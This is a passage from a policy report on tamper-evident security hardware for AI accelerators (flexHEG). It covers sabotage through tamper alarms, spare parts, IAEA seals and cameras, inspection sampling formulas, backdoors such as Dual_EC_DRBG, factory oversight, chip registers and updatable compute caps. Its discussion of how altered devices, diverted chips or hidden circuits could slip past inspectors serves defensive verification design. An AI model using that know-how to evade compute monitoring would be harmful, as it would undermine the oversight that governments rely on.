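Somebody could also trigger the tamper response on purpose. Staat and colleagues note that jamming their radio system sets off the alarm, but reason that the attacker gains nothing because the device then erases its secrets. That is true for a thief, but a saboteur who wants to destroy a rival's data centre would gain a great deal if the same alarm destroyed the accelerators. The metal case gives some protection against outside signals, but a destructive response would still make every sensor a possible target for sabotage.

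A milder approach is enough for verification. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signal confirming that its enclosure is intact. If the signal stops, inspectors would investigate the accelerator before anyone relies on its reports again.

### Repairs and spare parts

A sealed rack of 72 accelerators would have roughly ten hardware problems a year at the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run. How long the rack can stay closed depends on how many of those problems require a new part rather than just a restart.

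| Share needing a new part | Failures per rack per year | Failures in four years | Share of 72 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 1 | 4 | 6% |
| One in three | 3.3 | 13 | 19% |
| One in two | 5 | 20 | 28% |

The last column assumes that each failure disables one accelerator. A fault in a shared part, such as a main processor, could disable several. Newer hardware may also be more or less reliable than the H100s Meta used.

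Keeping a rack sealed for four years would therefore take much more spare capacity than data centres usually keep. Lenovo recommends spare trays equal to at least 2 per cent of those in use, but expects technicians to replace failed trays. Even in the most favourable row of the table, the spares inside a sealed rack would cost more than Petrie and Aarne estimate owners would accept in typical cases. If one interruption in three needs a new part, the cost approaches 20 per cent, which they consider acceptable only for projects with high-level political support.

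Spare accelerators are also easier to use in some systems than in others. In Nvidia's racks, all accelerators connect through central switches, so software can leave out a failed one fairly easily. Google's TPUs connect to their neighbours in a grid, so a failed one interrupts routes between others.

The owner can swap out a whole sealed tray immediately and repair it elsewhere. If one interruption in three needs a new part, a site with 100,000 accelerators would send about 13 trays a day for repair. Inspectors could supervise the repairs in a workshop, though removing each tray would take up to three healthy accelerators out of service. Designers could reduce the number of trays needing repair by putting drives, power supplies and other failure-prone parts outside the sealed boundary, provided that those parts carry only encrypted data.

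Destroying the accelerators when someone opens their enclosure makes repairs harder, because authorised technicians need a way to switch off the response. An attacker could try to steal or imitate their authorisation, and a government might order its own technicians to use it. Requiring approval from several parties would reduce the danger but slow down repairs. After a repair, someone has to reseal the tray. Staat and colleagues point out that owners cannot open and reseal a security mesh, whereas a radio system can record a new reference measurement once the case is closed. The inspectors would have to be present for that measurement, because the system would treat anything already hidden inside the case as normal.

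## What do nuclear seals and cameras teach about detecting tampering?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, has used seals since the 1960s to find out whether anyone opened a container while its inspectors were away. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 verification visits in 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). A verification-only flexHEG would need similar regular inspections, because tamper evidence is useful only if someone checks for it.

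Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expected verifying AI treaties to have a lot in common with verifying nuclear arms control. Both involve companies as well as governments, secrets that inspectors must not learn, opponents with a state's resources, and a national stock of items that also have civilian uses. Baker thought states would probably not accept checks for AI as costly as those for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a fairly low priority, but that this might change as the risks became more pressing.

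### How seals support the accounts

IAEA inspections are based on material accountancy, in which a state declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and inspectors measure some of it to check the declaration. Measuring everything again at every visit would take too long, so the agency also uses containment and surveillance. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines containment as the structures, containers or equipment that stop anyone from reaching or moving an item undetected. Surveillance is the collection of information by inspectors or recording devices. Together they preserve "continuity of knowledge", meaning that inspectors have good grounds to believe that a drum is the one they measured last year and still has the same contents.

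A seal joins the movable parts of a container so that nobody can get in without opening the seal or breaking the container. Inspectors have to examine the seal, the wire or cable that attaches it, and the container, because someone could have got in through a damaged container and left the seal intact. For a flexHEG, they would have to check the walls, pipe couplings and connectors as well as the tamper sensor.

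The IAEA treats a seal check as a yes-or-no test for evidence of tampering. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control depends on physical measurements of this kind, which trained experts can validate independently, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. A sealed chip would only partly answer this objection. Inspectors could physically check that nobody had altered the device and then trust its count of operations, but they still would not know what the finished model might do.

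### The main types of seal

Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes the oldest seal still in use, a copper and brass cap about the size of a coin. An inspector passes a stranded wire around the item, threads it through the seal's base and snaps the cap on. The cap and base have unique markings inside. Later, the inspector returns to check the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the whole seal back to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. Staff there open it and compare the markings with an image taken before use. The inspector needs a new seal to close the container again.

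These seals are cheap to make but laborious to check. Smartt, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, told Nuclear Engineering International that the material costs perhaps a dollar, but that examining the returned seals takes about two members of staff. Smartt also called checking for tampering "relatively subjective", because it depends partly on how a seal looks and feels to the examiner.

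A newer seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, does not need to be sent to Vienna. The inspector attaches it without tools, takes three reference photographs through a special lens and records its location. On the next visit, the inspector photographs it again with the same device and compares the images on the spot. The seal has no battery or electronics, and it is gradually replacing the metal cap.

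Fibre-optic seals use a loop of glass or plastic strands instead of a wire. Light shining through the cut ends makes a distinctive pattern, which the inspector photographs when closing the seal and again at the next visit. Inspectors can therefore check the seal's identity and condition without removing it.

Electronic seals also often use a fibre-optic loop, but they monitor it continuously. A battery-powered circuit records every opening and closing, and cryptography protects the seal's identity and its log. Inspectors can read the log on site or, where the equipment allows, remotely, and they can reuse the seal. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that a new model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, had begun to replace the older type and was in use at eight facilities in four states. "Asymmetric" presumably refers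 to public-key cryptography, which would let people check the seal's signatures without holding its secret key.

The electronic seal is the closest of these devices to a flexHEG. It is a small computer that stores a key and signs a record of events in a building controlled by the inspected party. Its job is far simpler, though, because it only has to report whether the loop was open or closed and when.

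At some spent fuel stores, the IAEA now uses a laser curtain that detects anyone entering a defined area, so it doesn't have to seal each cask separately. By the end of 2024, it had installed these curtains at five facilities in four states. A data centre could put a similar curtain around a row of racks, but technicians would set it off far more often than anyone disturbs stored spent fuel.

### Cameras that protect their own keys

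Surveillance cameras cover the periods when inspectors are away. The IAEA keeps its current cameras in tamper-indicating containers, with batteries that can run them for long periods if the power fails. Each camera encrypts its images and adds a code that reveals any later change. If somebody tampers with the housing, the camera can destroy its cryptographic keys. This makes it tamper-responsive in this report's terms, though it protects only information. Opening an electronic seal can also trigger a camera, which gives inspectors a picture to compare with the log entry.

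By mid-2025 the agency had almost finished replacing its older cameras. It had also authorised deep-learning software to review surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada, which substantially reduces inspectors' review time.

The IAEA reports availability above 99.9 per cent for its digital cameras, electronic seals and other field instruments, counting system failures as a share of all uses. Even so, if one device in 1,000 failed during a check of 100,000 accelerators, inspectors would have to find out why 100 had not reported. The IAEA uses backup components and preventive maintenance to achieve that availability, and both cost more when the equipment is sealed inside a server.

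### Trusting equipment in the inspected state's building

The state under inspection controls the building, the electricity and often the network that carries the data. Inspectors can accept a camera's images only if they know the images came from that camera and nobody has changed them. The IAEA calls this authentication. Digital signatures provide part of it, but anyone who gained access to the signing key could sign false images. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) explains that authentication therefore requires tamper indication. It gives three months as an example of how long a device may have to work without an inspector present.

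The inspected state also has reasons to want reliable equipment. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, the camera housings record the details of any tampering so that both the agency and its member states can trust the data. Only authorised inspectors and staff can decrypt the images, and the agency sends data out of the country only with the state's agreement.

Inspectors and the party they inspect sometimes use the same device. The IAEA calls this joint use, and the other user may be a state, a regional authority or the plant operator. The agency authorises the equipment for a specific use, and documents specify who may do what with it and which extra measures keep the agency's conclusions independent. State and regional authorities supply some of the cameras and help write the software that analyses the data.

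Before using any device, the IAEA confirms that the complete system meets its design requirements and assesses how somebody might compromise it. It also identifies the security-critical components. If one of these is compromised, the agency can no longer authenticate the device's data or draw independent conclusions from it. A flexHEG would also be joint-use equipment, since its owner runs a business on it and a foreign government relies on its reports. IAEA practice suggests keeping the list of security-critical components short. For a flexHEG, the list would include at least the signing key, the guarantee processor and its firmware, and the tamper sensors. An accelerator behind an interlock might be left off the list for rules that the interlock can check without the chip's own readings.

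### How many devices do inspectors have to check?

Researchers who test seals for vulnerabilities, such as Roger Johnston's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, have defeated many kinds. The usual reply is that a cheat must get past several layers of protection on many devices, not just one seal on a workbench, and leave no trace on any device that inspectors happen to choose.

Suppose a data centre has altered 1 per cent of its devices and inspectors check 300 at random. By the earlier formula for random checks of records, the chance of finding at least one altered device is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If the data centre has altered only 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999^300, or 26 per cent, and the inspectors need to check about 3,000 devices to get back to 95 per cent.

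The IAEA does this sum in reverse, by asking how many items it has to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing every altered one, and D is the smallest number a cheat would need to alter to achieve its goal. For nuclear material, D depends on how much uranium or plutonium the state would have to divert. For AI chips, D would depend on the rule.

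The table applies the formula to 100,000 separately sealed accelerators. The second column assumes Nvidia Rubin GPUs running at 40 per cent of their 8-bit speed for about five and a half months.

| Altered accelerators | Operations they could hide | Checks for a 50% chance of detection | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^26 | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| 100 | 10^25 | 691 | 2,277 | 2,952 |
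| 10 | 10^24 | 6,697 | 20,568 | 25,887 |

The IAEA commonly aims for a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of detection, so 95 per cent is stricter than its usual high level. Even so, 300 checks would be enough to protect a cap of 10^26 operations, because someone with far fewer than 1,000 altered chips would take years to reach it. To protect a cap of 10^24, inspectors would have to examine almost 26,000 devices at one site. The IAEA verified about that many seals worldwide in 2023, when its staff spent 14,302 days in the field on all verification work. A thief who wants a model's weights may need to open only one device, so inspectors would have to check 95,000 of the 100,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

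These figures assume that an inspector who examines an altered device always recognises it. If 1 per cent of devices are altered and the inspector recognises only half of the altered ones examined, 300 checks give a 78 per cent chance of detection. The chance falls to 26 per cent if the inspector recognises one in ten, and to 3 per cent if the inspector recognises one in a hundred. If a state found a way to open enclosures without leaving any traces, checking more of them would not help.

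This is a good reason to combine different kinds of protection. A flaw in a mesh would probably not also defeat a camera in the aisle or a radio sensor in the rack, and cameras and sensors monitor continuously, whereas inspectors examine a sample. Inspectors could also take some of the sampled accelerators apart in a laboratory, much as IAEA staff open metal seals in Vienna. If they destroyed 300 accelerators out of 100,000, the owner would lose 0.3 per cent of its stock, which is within the 1 to 2 per cent that Petrie and Aarne guess owners would typically tolerate, but destroying 2,952 would exceed that range.

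False alarms also limit the number of checks. The IAEA generally accepts a false alarm rate of around 1 per cent in its statistical tests of material accounts. If a check of sealed accelerators had that rate, inspecting 300 unaltered devices would produce at least one false alarm 95 per cent of the time. Inspecting 300 devices at a site where 1 per cent had been altered would find at least one altered device equally often, so one suspicious device would be almost no evidence that the owner was cheating. The check needs a much lower false alarm rate, or inspectors need a second, more thorough test for every device that fails the first.

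Inspectors also have to select devices unpredictably and from a complete list. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could divert devices to a secret data centre, or corrupt the manufacturing process, instead of tampering with devices in a known building. Random checks in the known building would miss the diverted devices, which is one reason for chip registers and factory oversight.

### Repairs in a data hall

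Nuclear material is often easy to keep sealed because nobody needs to touch it. An inspector can seal a cask of spent fuel and come back years later, so a broken seal is unusual and needs an explanation. Technicians in a data hall, however, open equipment every day. At the failure rate estimated earlier from Meta's training run, a site with 100,000 accelerators in sealed trays of four might send 13 trays a day for repair. That would mean about 4,700 broken seals a year, or a fifth of the number of seals the IAEA checked worldwide in 2025.

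Frequent repairs also give a cheat an excuse to open trays, whereas a missing seal on a tray in a locked store would attract attention. Inspectors would do better to choose trays to check after repair than to watch a random selection of repairs, because a technician who meant to alter a tray could wait for a repair that nobody was watching. After the repair, it is too late to undo the alteration. By the IAEA's formula, if technicians had altered 100 of the 4,700 trays, inspectors would need to check 139 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If they had altered only ten, inspectors would need to check 1,217, or more than three a day.

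Parts of the nuclear industry also have to handle seals frequently. Sweden plans to bury its spent fuel in a deep repository, where workers will apply and remove seals on transport casks about once a day for several decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) concludes that requiring IAEA inspectors to handle every seal would be too burdensome, and considers seals that the operator's own staff could apply, check and remove. Because the inspected party would be handling the seals, each seal would have to produce a record that inspectors could trust. Even this site would handle seals at a small fraction of the data hall's rate.

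Finland's planned repository offers a more useful model. The IAEA and the European Commission are developing a system for it that compares the operator's declarations with sensor readings almost as events happen. When the two match, the system can notify the operator that a step that is hard to reverse, such as welding a canister shut, may go ahead. In a data hall, the operator could declare that it was removing a particular tray because an accelerator had failed. The tray's electronic seal and a camera in the aisle would record the removal. The system would allow the tray back into service only if its journey to the workshop matched the declaration. Inspectors could then concentrate on the mismatches and a random sample of the rest.

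### When the record has a gap

A broken seal doesn't prove that anything is missing. Staff may have broken it by accident or in an emergency, in which case the state has to tell the IAEA as quickly as possible. The agency then measures the material again to check whether any is missing. Where remeasuring is difficult, it normally uses two containment or surveillance measures together so that it doesn't have to rely on just one.

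Seals and cameras can preserve knowledge through a long interruption in inspections, provided that inspectors eventually return or the data can be sent out. In Ukraine, remote data collection, cameras and other monitoring equipment helped the IAEA keep track of material at facilities that its inspectors had difficulty reaching. IAEA (2026) records that the agency stopped its verification work in Iran when military attacks began in June 2025 and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors. A year later, its head, Rafael Grossi, said that the first goal of any visit would be to see whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before the conflict. Iran had not told the agency how much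 of it had survived or where it was, and the seals could not stop anyone from moving it or alert the agency if someone did.

If inspectors find those seals broken, they can still weigh and analyse the uranium that remains. Computation leaves no comparable material behind, so after a gap in monitoring, inspectors can count the chips but cannot measure how many operations they performed during it.

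They could instead assume the worst, which is that each tray sent for repair spends one day outside the monitoring system with three working accelerators, again Rubin GPUs at 40 per cent of their speed. Each tray could perform about 1.8 × 10^21 operations that day, and 4,700 trays could perform about 9 × 10^24 in a year. That is just under a tenth of a 10^26 cap, so a treaty could count it against the owner's allowance without much harm, but it is about nine times a cap of 10^24. An owner could lower the figure by removing the working accelerators' power supply in view of a camera before the tray left the hall. Inspectors would still have to examine the guarantee processor before the tray returned to service, because a device altered during that day could sign false receipts for years.

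## How could rival states trust the same device?

Seals and cameras can reveal that somebody opened a device, but not a flaw that its designer or maker put there. A government that relies on guarantee processors therefore has to trust that they bind the other side and have no hidden way to sign false receipts. It also has to trust that its own devices contain no secret function that copies model weights or shuts down its data centres. The country that designs or makes the device has the best opportunity to add either kind of flaw. American companies design most of the leading accelerators and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, so China would worry about a device built into them, and the United States would worry just as much about a Chinese one.

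Petrie and colleagues conclude that the devices would have to be fully open source before all parties could trust them. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard based on existing technology. For a permanent standard, the parties could review an existing design, create a new one together or combine parts from each side.

### Review an old design or make a new one

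Companies already sell security modules, so reviewing an existing product looks cheapest. But makers often tie the security functions to their own processors, so other companies can't easily copy them. Makers also design for commercial threats and hurry to release chips before their competitors, and most buyers can't judge how secure a chip is. Aarne and Petrie see more promise in non-profit, open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, whose small budgets governments could easily increase.

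In a joint review, experts from each side would ask the designers to justify every choice. If a very suspicious state still rejected any design that began in a rival's laboratory, the parties would have to design the device together from the start. Anyone who tried to add a weakness would then have to justify it to people who could ask why an alternative would not work as well. Designing a guarantee processor might take 10 to 40 person-years, and international negotiations over the details would add to that.

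### Parts from each side

Two blocs of states that cannot cooperate closely could each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Nobody could get a false result accepted without corrupting both. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device, provided they believed the blocs were not colluding.

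The drawback is that either processor can stop the accelerator. A fault that changes one output would stop it, and so would a hidden command from the bloc that made the processor. The owner might not be able to tell which had happened. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this risk of sabotage and also describe a version with three processors, in which two have to agree.

| Arrangement | Hostile processors needed to approve a false result | Hostile processors needed to halt the chip |
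|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 | 1 |
| Two that must match | 2 | 1 |
| Three, of which two must agree | 2 | 2 |

Voting protects both sides only if the three makers are independent. If two rival blocs make all three processors, one bloc makes two of them and can outvote the other, so the third processor has to come from a country that both trust.

The processors also have to produce identical outputs, which takes some care. Two separate random number generators would choose different session keys, for example, so the processors would have to combine their random numbers first. A verification-only device could avoid some of these difficulties. Each processor could sign its own report, and foreign governments could insist on seeing both signatures. A disagreement between the reports would then lead to an inspection without stopping the owner's work.

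A device that enforces rules needs a circuit to compare the two processors' outputs, and an attacker who reaches that circuit can bypass both processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with nested enclosures from different blocs, so that an intruder has to defeat them all. But if each enclosure can destroy the accelerator, adding a second would double the losses from false alarms, from about 5 per cent to about 10 per cent over five years in the earlier example. A hostile maker could also build a secret trigger into its enclosure.

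They think redundancy might raise the cost of protection from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent, and that this would not make the scheme unworkable. But they also guess that owners would tolerate only 5 per cent to satisfy regulations.

Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make them strong. The same arrangement would not work for the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in the part that checks operating licences could let one bloc restrict the other's chips in ways nobody had agreed to.

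### What mathematicians can prove

Code and circuit designs have exact definitions, so engineers can use formal verification to prove that they follow a specification for every input. No equivalent proof exists for a mesh or a layer of resin, whose strength depends on materials, workmanship and the tools an attacker might invent. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the parties could adapt existing firmware and logic, but might have to design the physical defences together.

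Petrie and Aarne mention seL4, an open-source operating-system kernel, the small core program that controls all the others. Its developers first proved it correct in 2009, using about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. The work took roughly 20 person-years, including developing new tools. By 2026 companies were using large proofs for commercial infrastructure such as Amazon's Nitro servers. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia's security logic for the small processors on its GPUs also appears to be formally verified.

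AI systems can now write much of a proof like this, which could make it practical to verify new firmware each time the parties change a rule. Rival governments would not have to trust the AI, because a small program checks every step of the proof and each government can write its own checker. People still have to agree on the specification, because a proof that firmware counts operations correctly is little use if the definition of an operation has a loophole.

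A proof about firmware also holds only if the chip works as described. A voltage glitch or a few extra transistors added at the factory can make it behave differently. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the chip's layout and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. Scanning destroys a chip, so only a sample can be checked. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested this kind of comparison. One team made 40 small changes to the design files of four chips, and another found 37 of them by comparing the files with electron microscope images of the real chips. The three it missed were all on the most advanced chip, made with a 28-nanometre process, which is still much coarser than the processes used for current accelerators. The part of a guarantee processor that holds keys and checks signatures could use an older process,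 which would make it easier to inspect.

Programmable logic is another way to limit a factory's ability to tamper with a chip. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a regular grid of simple circuits whose function depends on a configuration that the user loads after the chip is made. Outsiders can audit the configuration, and irregularities should be easier to spot in a uniform grid. Users can also choose among many configurations that do the same job. Because the factory doesn't know which part of the grid will perform a sensitive step, it doesn't know where to put a hidden circuit.

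### A published standard that nobody could clear

Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, shows why publishing a design may not settle suspicions about it. NIST published the method in a 2006 standard. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure common in cryptography. The standard listed both points but did not show how they were chosen.

Leaving out some details, the generator starts each step with a secret number s. It uses s × Q as its output and s × P as the source of its next secret number. Suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = d × Q. Multiplying the output by d then gives

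d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

which reveals the next secret number and therefore all later outputs. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but an attacker needs to try only 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities to replace them.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, both at Microsoft, pointed this out in 2007. A suitable d certainly exists, but nobody can feasibly calculate it from P and Q. Someone who picked d first and used it to choose the points would know it, and outsiders could not tell whether the US National Security Agency (NSA), which had helped develop the method, had done this. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had.

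Public reviewers found the possible backdoor within about a year but could not tell whether anyone held the key. Formal verification would not have helped, because a chip that followed the standard perfectly would still have had the same weakness. A joint design process might have prevented the dispute, since the parties could have insisted on deriving the points from numbers that each side contributed.

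Aarne and Petrie also mention DES, an encryption standard that IBM developed in the 1970s with some involvement from the NSA. For more than a decade, critics suspected a backdoor in its unexplained internal tables, which had in fact been secretly strengthened. Around 1990, academic cryptographers discovered a powerful new kind of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well.

### Watching the factories

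A sound design helps little if a factory makes something else. Aarne and Petrie propose locking the production machines so they make only the approved design unless a representative of the international body authorises a change. Cameras and staff from each major bloc would monitor the production lines. The factory would send its guarantee processors in tamper-evident packaging to randomly chosen testing sites run by someone else.

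Testers would then examine perhaps one finished device in a thousand. They would feed it unexpected inputs, try to trigger the tamper response and compare some of the chips with the published design. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, testers would have a 63 per cent chance of selecting at least one of them. Sampling three in a thousand would raise the chance to 95 per cent. Like random inspections of a data centre, sampling works only if the tampering is widespread and testers can recognise it.

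Random delivery makes a batch of altered devices less useful to an attacker. If a million devices include 1,000 altered ones, a customer who receives 100,000 at random will get only about 100 of them. The attacker would also have to corrupt the delivery process, or alter many more devices and risk detection at the factory.

Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the whole oversight procedure and paying outsiders to find weaknesses in it. Secrecy would achieve little because the main suspects are the participating governments, which would know the procedure anyway. Aarne and Petrie expect even an imperfect version to make the factory harder to compromise than the finished devices. The political obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. For accelerators made by TSMC, the scheme could require Taiwan to admit representatives of the Chinese government to its most valuable factories.

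### Registers and missing chips

A register would give inspectors the complete list they need for random checks and let governments link a breach to a particular owner. Aarne and Petrie would include data centres, chip factories, some chipmaking equipment, and powerful chips that lack guarantee processors. They would begin with a census based on chip makers' sales records, and hope to retrofit some of the older chips afterwards. They expect good coverage because a fairly small number of companies hold most of the chips in large data centres, but they accept that a census could not rule out secret government sites.

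Smuggled chips would complicate the census. Aarne and Petrie note that tighter US export rules in October 2023 led to widespread smuggling. A Chinese company that declared such chips might be admitting to a breach of US law, so an accurate census would probably need an amnesty.

Chips can also disappear after registration. An owner might report that devices were stolen, lost in a warehouse fire or thrown away after they failed, and some of these reports would be true. Inspectors could demand the remains of failed devices, and Aarne and Petrie suggest destroying them at a trusted facility. Devices could also record when they were switched off and regularly prove their approximate location, though none of these measures would recover a device that had already disappeared.

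Even a low rate of losses could matter. If a country with a million Rubin GPUs reported 0.1 per cent of them missing, those 1,000 GPUs would be enough to reach a cap of 10^26 operations within six months. Intelligence agencies would look for secret data centres, but these GPUs would fill only 14 racks and need about 3 megawatts, no more than an ordinary factory might use.

The danger from missing devices depends on how they work. A device that requires regular updates would stop working when its firmware expired, unless the thief could defeat the enclosure. A verification-only device would keep running as an ordinary accelerator. Verification may make a treaty more stable in other ways, but it relies more on the register.

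### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are far from negotiating such a system. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

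The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for cooperation to keep AI under human control, but no remarks on AI from Trump. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) the same day. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that used AI, and no autonomous AI in "major military actions". According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side explained how this would work.

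These statements do not limit training or provide for inspections or a register of chips. The military principle would also be hard for a flexHEG to check. A guarantee processor could require an officer's digital signature before releasing a result, but it could not verify that the officer had thought about the decision.

Competition over chips was growing at the same time. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy with a licence because it was trying to build its own. A shared guarantee processor would therefore have to work with Chinese accelerators as well as American ones, and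 foreign inspectors would need access to the Chinese factories that make them.

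## Why make the rules changeable instead of fixing them in hardware?

FlexHEG's designers prefer changeable rules, even though these require signatures, clocks and expiring firmware. Rival governments could instead agree on one limit and have the factory build it permanently into every chip, so that nobody would hold a key that could change the rules. But the designers expect the dangerous uses of AI to shift, and chips to stay in service after training methods have changed. They also expect rules to contain mistakes, new treaties to take too long and some restrictions to prove unnecessary. The evidence is stronger for some of these five arguments than for others.

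### A limit on the wrong feature

According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), technical researchers cannot foresee every policy use of security hardware or know which uses governments will want. But they cannot wait for the risks to become clear, because hardware takes so long to reach the market. This makes adaptable mechanisms more valuable. A US export rule shows how hard it is to choose the right limit in advance.

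In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China through its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule applied to chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for arithmetic speed and one for the total transfer rate to and from other chips, not counting memory. The transfer threshold was 600 GB/s, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). It was plausible to limit transfer rates because frontier training depends on fast links between chips.

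Nvidia's H100 exceeded both thresholds. For Chinese customers, the company made the H800, which did AI arithmetic at the same speed but had an NVLink connection of 400 GB/s instead of 900. The H800's arithmetic speed was more than three times the threshold, but Nvidia could sell the chip because its connection speed was below the other threshold.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, according to its technical report of December 2024. V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. To cope with the slow links, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 compute units for communication and restricted how widely the model could send each token. Working around the limit took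 computing power and engineering time, but V3 was still competitive with leading American models.

By then the United States had changed the rule. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed as a test because chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as Export Compliance Daily quotes the agency. The new rule relied on arithmetic speed and on performance density, which is speed relative to the chip's area. According to Baker McKenzie, the agency added the density test because buyers might combine many smaller chips to match one restricted chip. The revision also stopped controlling certain high-end gaming chips. It ended legal sales of the H800 but could not affect the H800s already in China, and V3 appeared more than a year later.

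The episode supports the argument that regulators cannot reliably choose a limit in advance. It is weaker evidence that updatable chips would have solved the problem, because Chinese companies would have been unlikely to buy chips that a US agency could later slow down. They might accept such chips under a treaty that gave their own government a say in every change.

Rules based on training compute have been unstable too. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise that threshold tenfold.

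### How a fixed cap loses its force

Even a well-chosen cap on training computation allows more capable models as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, developers need only 1/81 (1/3^4) as much computation to train the same model after four years. A cap of 10^26 operations would then permit a model that would have taken about 8 × 10^27 operations when the cap was set.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Their data ended in 2023. Over four years, halving every 14 months would cut the computation needed by a factor of about 11, while halving every 5 months would cut it by a factor of about 780.

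| Time for the required computation to halve | Efficiency gain per year | Gain over four years | Original computation matched by 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 11 times | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 64 times | 6.4 × 10^27 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 776 times | 7.8 × 10^28 |

These figures cover the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also improve models through reinforcement learning, which can take much less computation. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1, a model much better at mathematics and programming, took about 147,000 H800-hours. That was about 5 per cent of the time spent training V3, so a cap that allowed V3 would very probably have allowed R1.

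Developers can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which Ansari notes can change how risky the model is without further training. Lowering a training cap would not address this directly, so governments would need a different kind of rule, perhaps one about how developers deploy models. Ansari also describes distillation, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model above a threshold, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller model that falls below the threshold. A cap enforced on every chip would block the teacher, but a rule that covered only released models would not apply to it.

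Hardware changes slowly by comparison. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and another 4 years to deploy them widely. If engineers fixed the compute cap at the start and efficiency tripled each year, then by the time the chips were in wide use, the cap would permit models that would originally have needed 420 to 6,600 times as much compute as it allows.

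With changeable rules, governments could instead cut the cap to a third of its previous level each year, bringing it to about 1.2 × 10^24 operations after four years. A cap that low would be hard to verify, because a single rack could reach it within weeks and inspectors would have to check tens of thousands of devices at a large site. Ansari also cites another researcher's warning that thresholds low enough to stop attacks from very small models would disrupt much legitimate work in universities and businesses. Updates can therefore keep a cap effective only while it stays high enough to be verified and to avoid disrupting too much legitimate work.

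Aarne and Petrie reply that better methods also improve the largest models. Those with the most computing power would stay ahead and could use their models to defend against weaker ones, so governments need only control the frontier as it moves. This is a reason to let a cap rise over time. The argument is weaker if one strict cap binds everybody, because nobody could then train the larger model the defence depends on.

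### Repairs, speed and second thoughts

The least speculative reason to allow updates is the need for repairs. Petrie and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably fix a rule's bugs and loopholes without being able to force users to update it. Some of these would be errors in code, and others would be errors in definition, such as a FLOP rule that does not say whether repeated calculations count. Cryptographic methods can also become obsolete, and Ansari cites a warning that when such a method is built into hardware, the owner has to replace the hardware.

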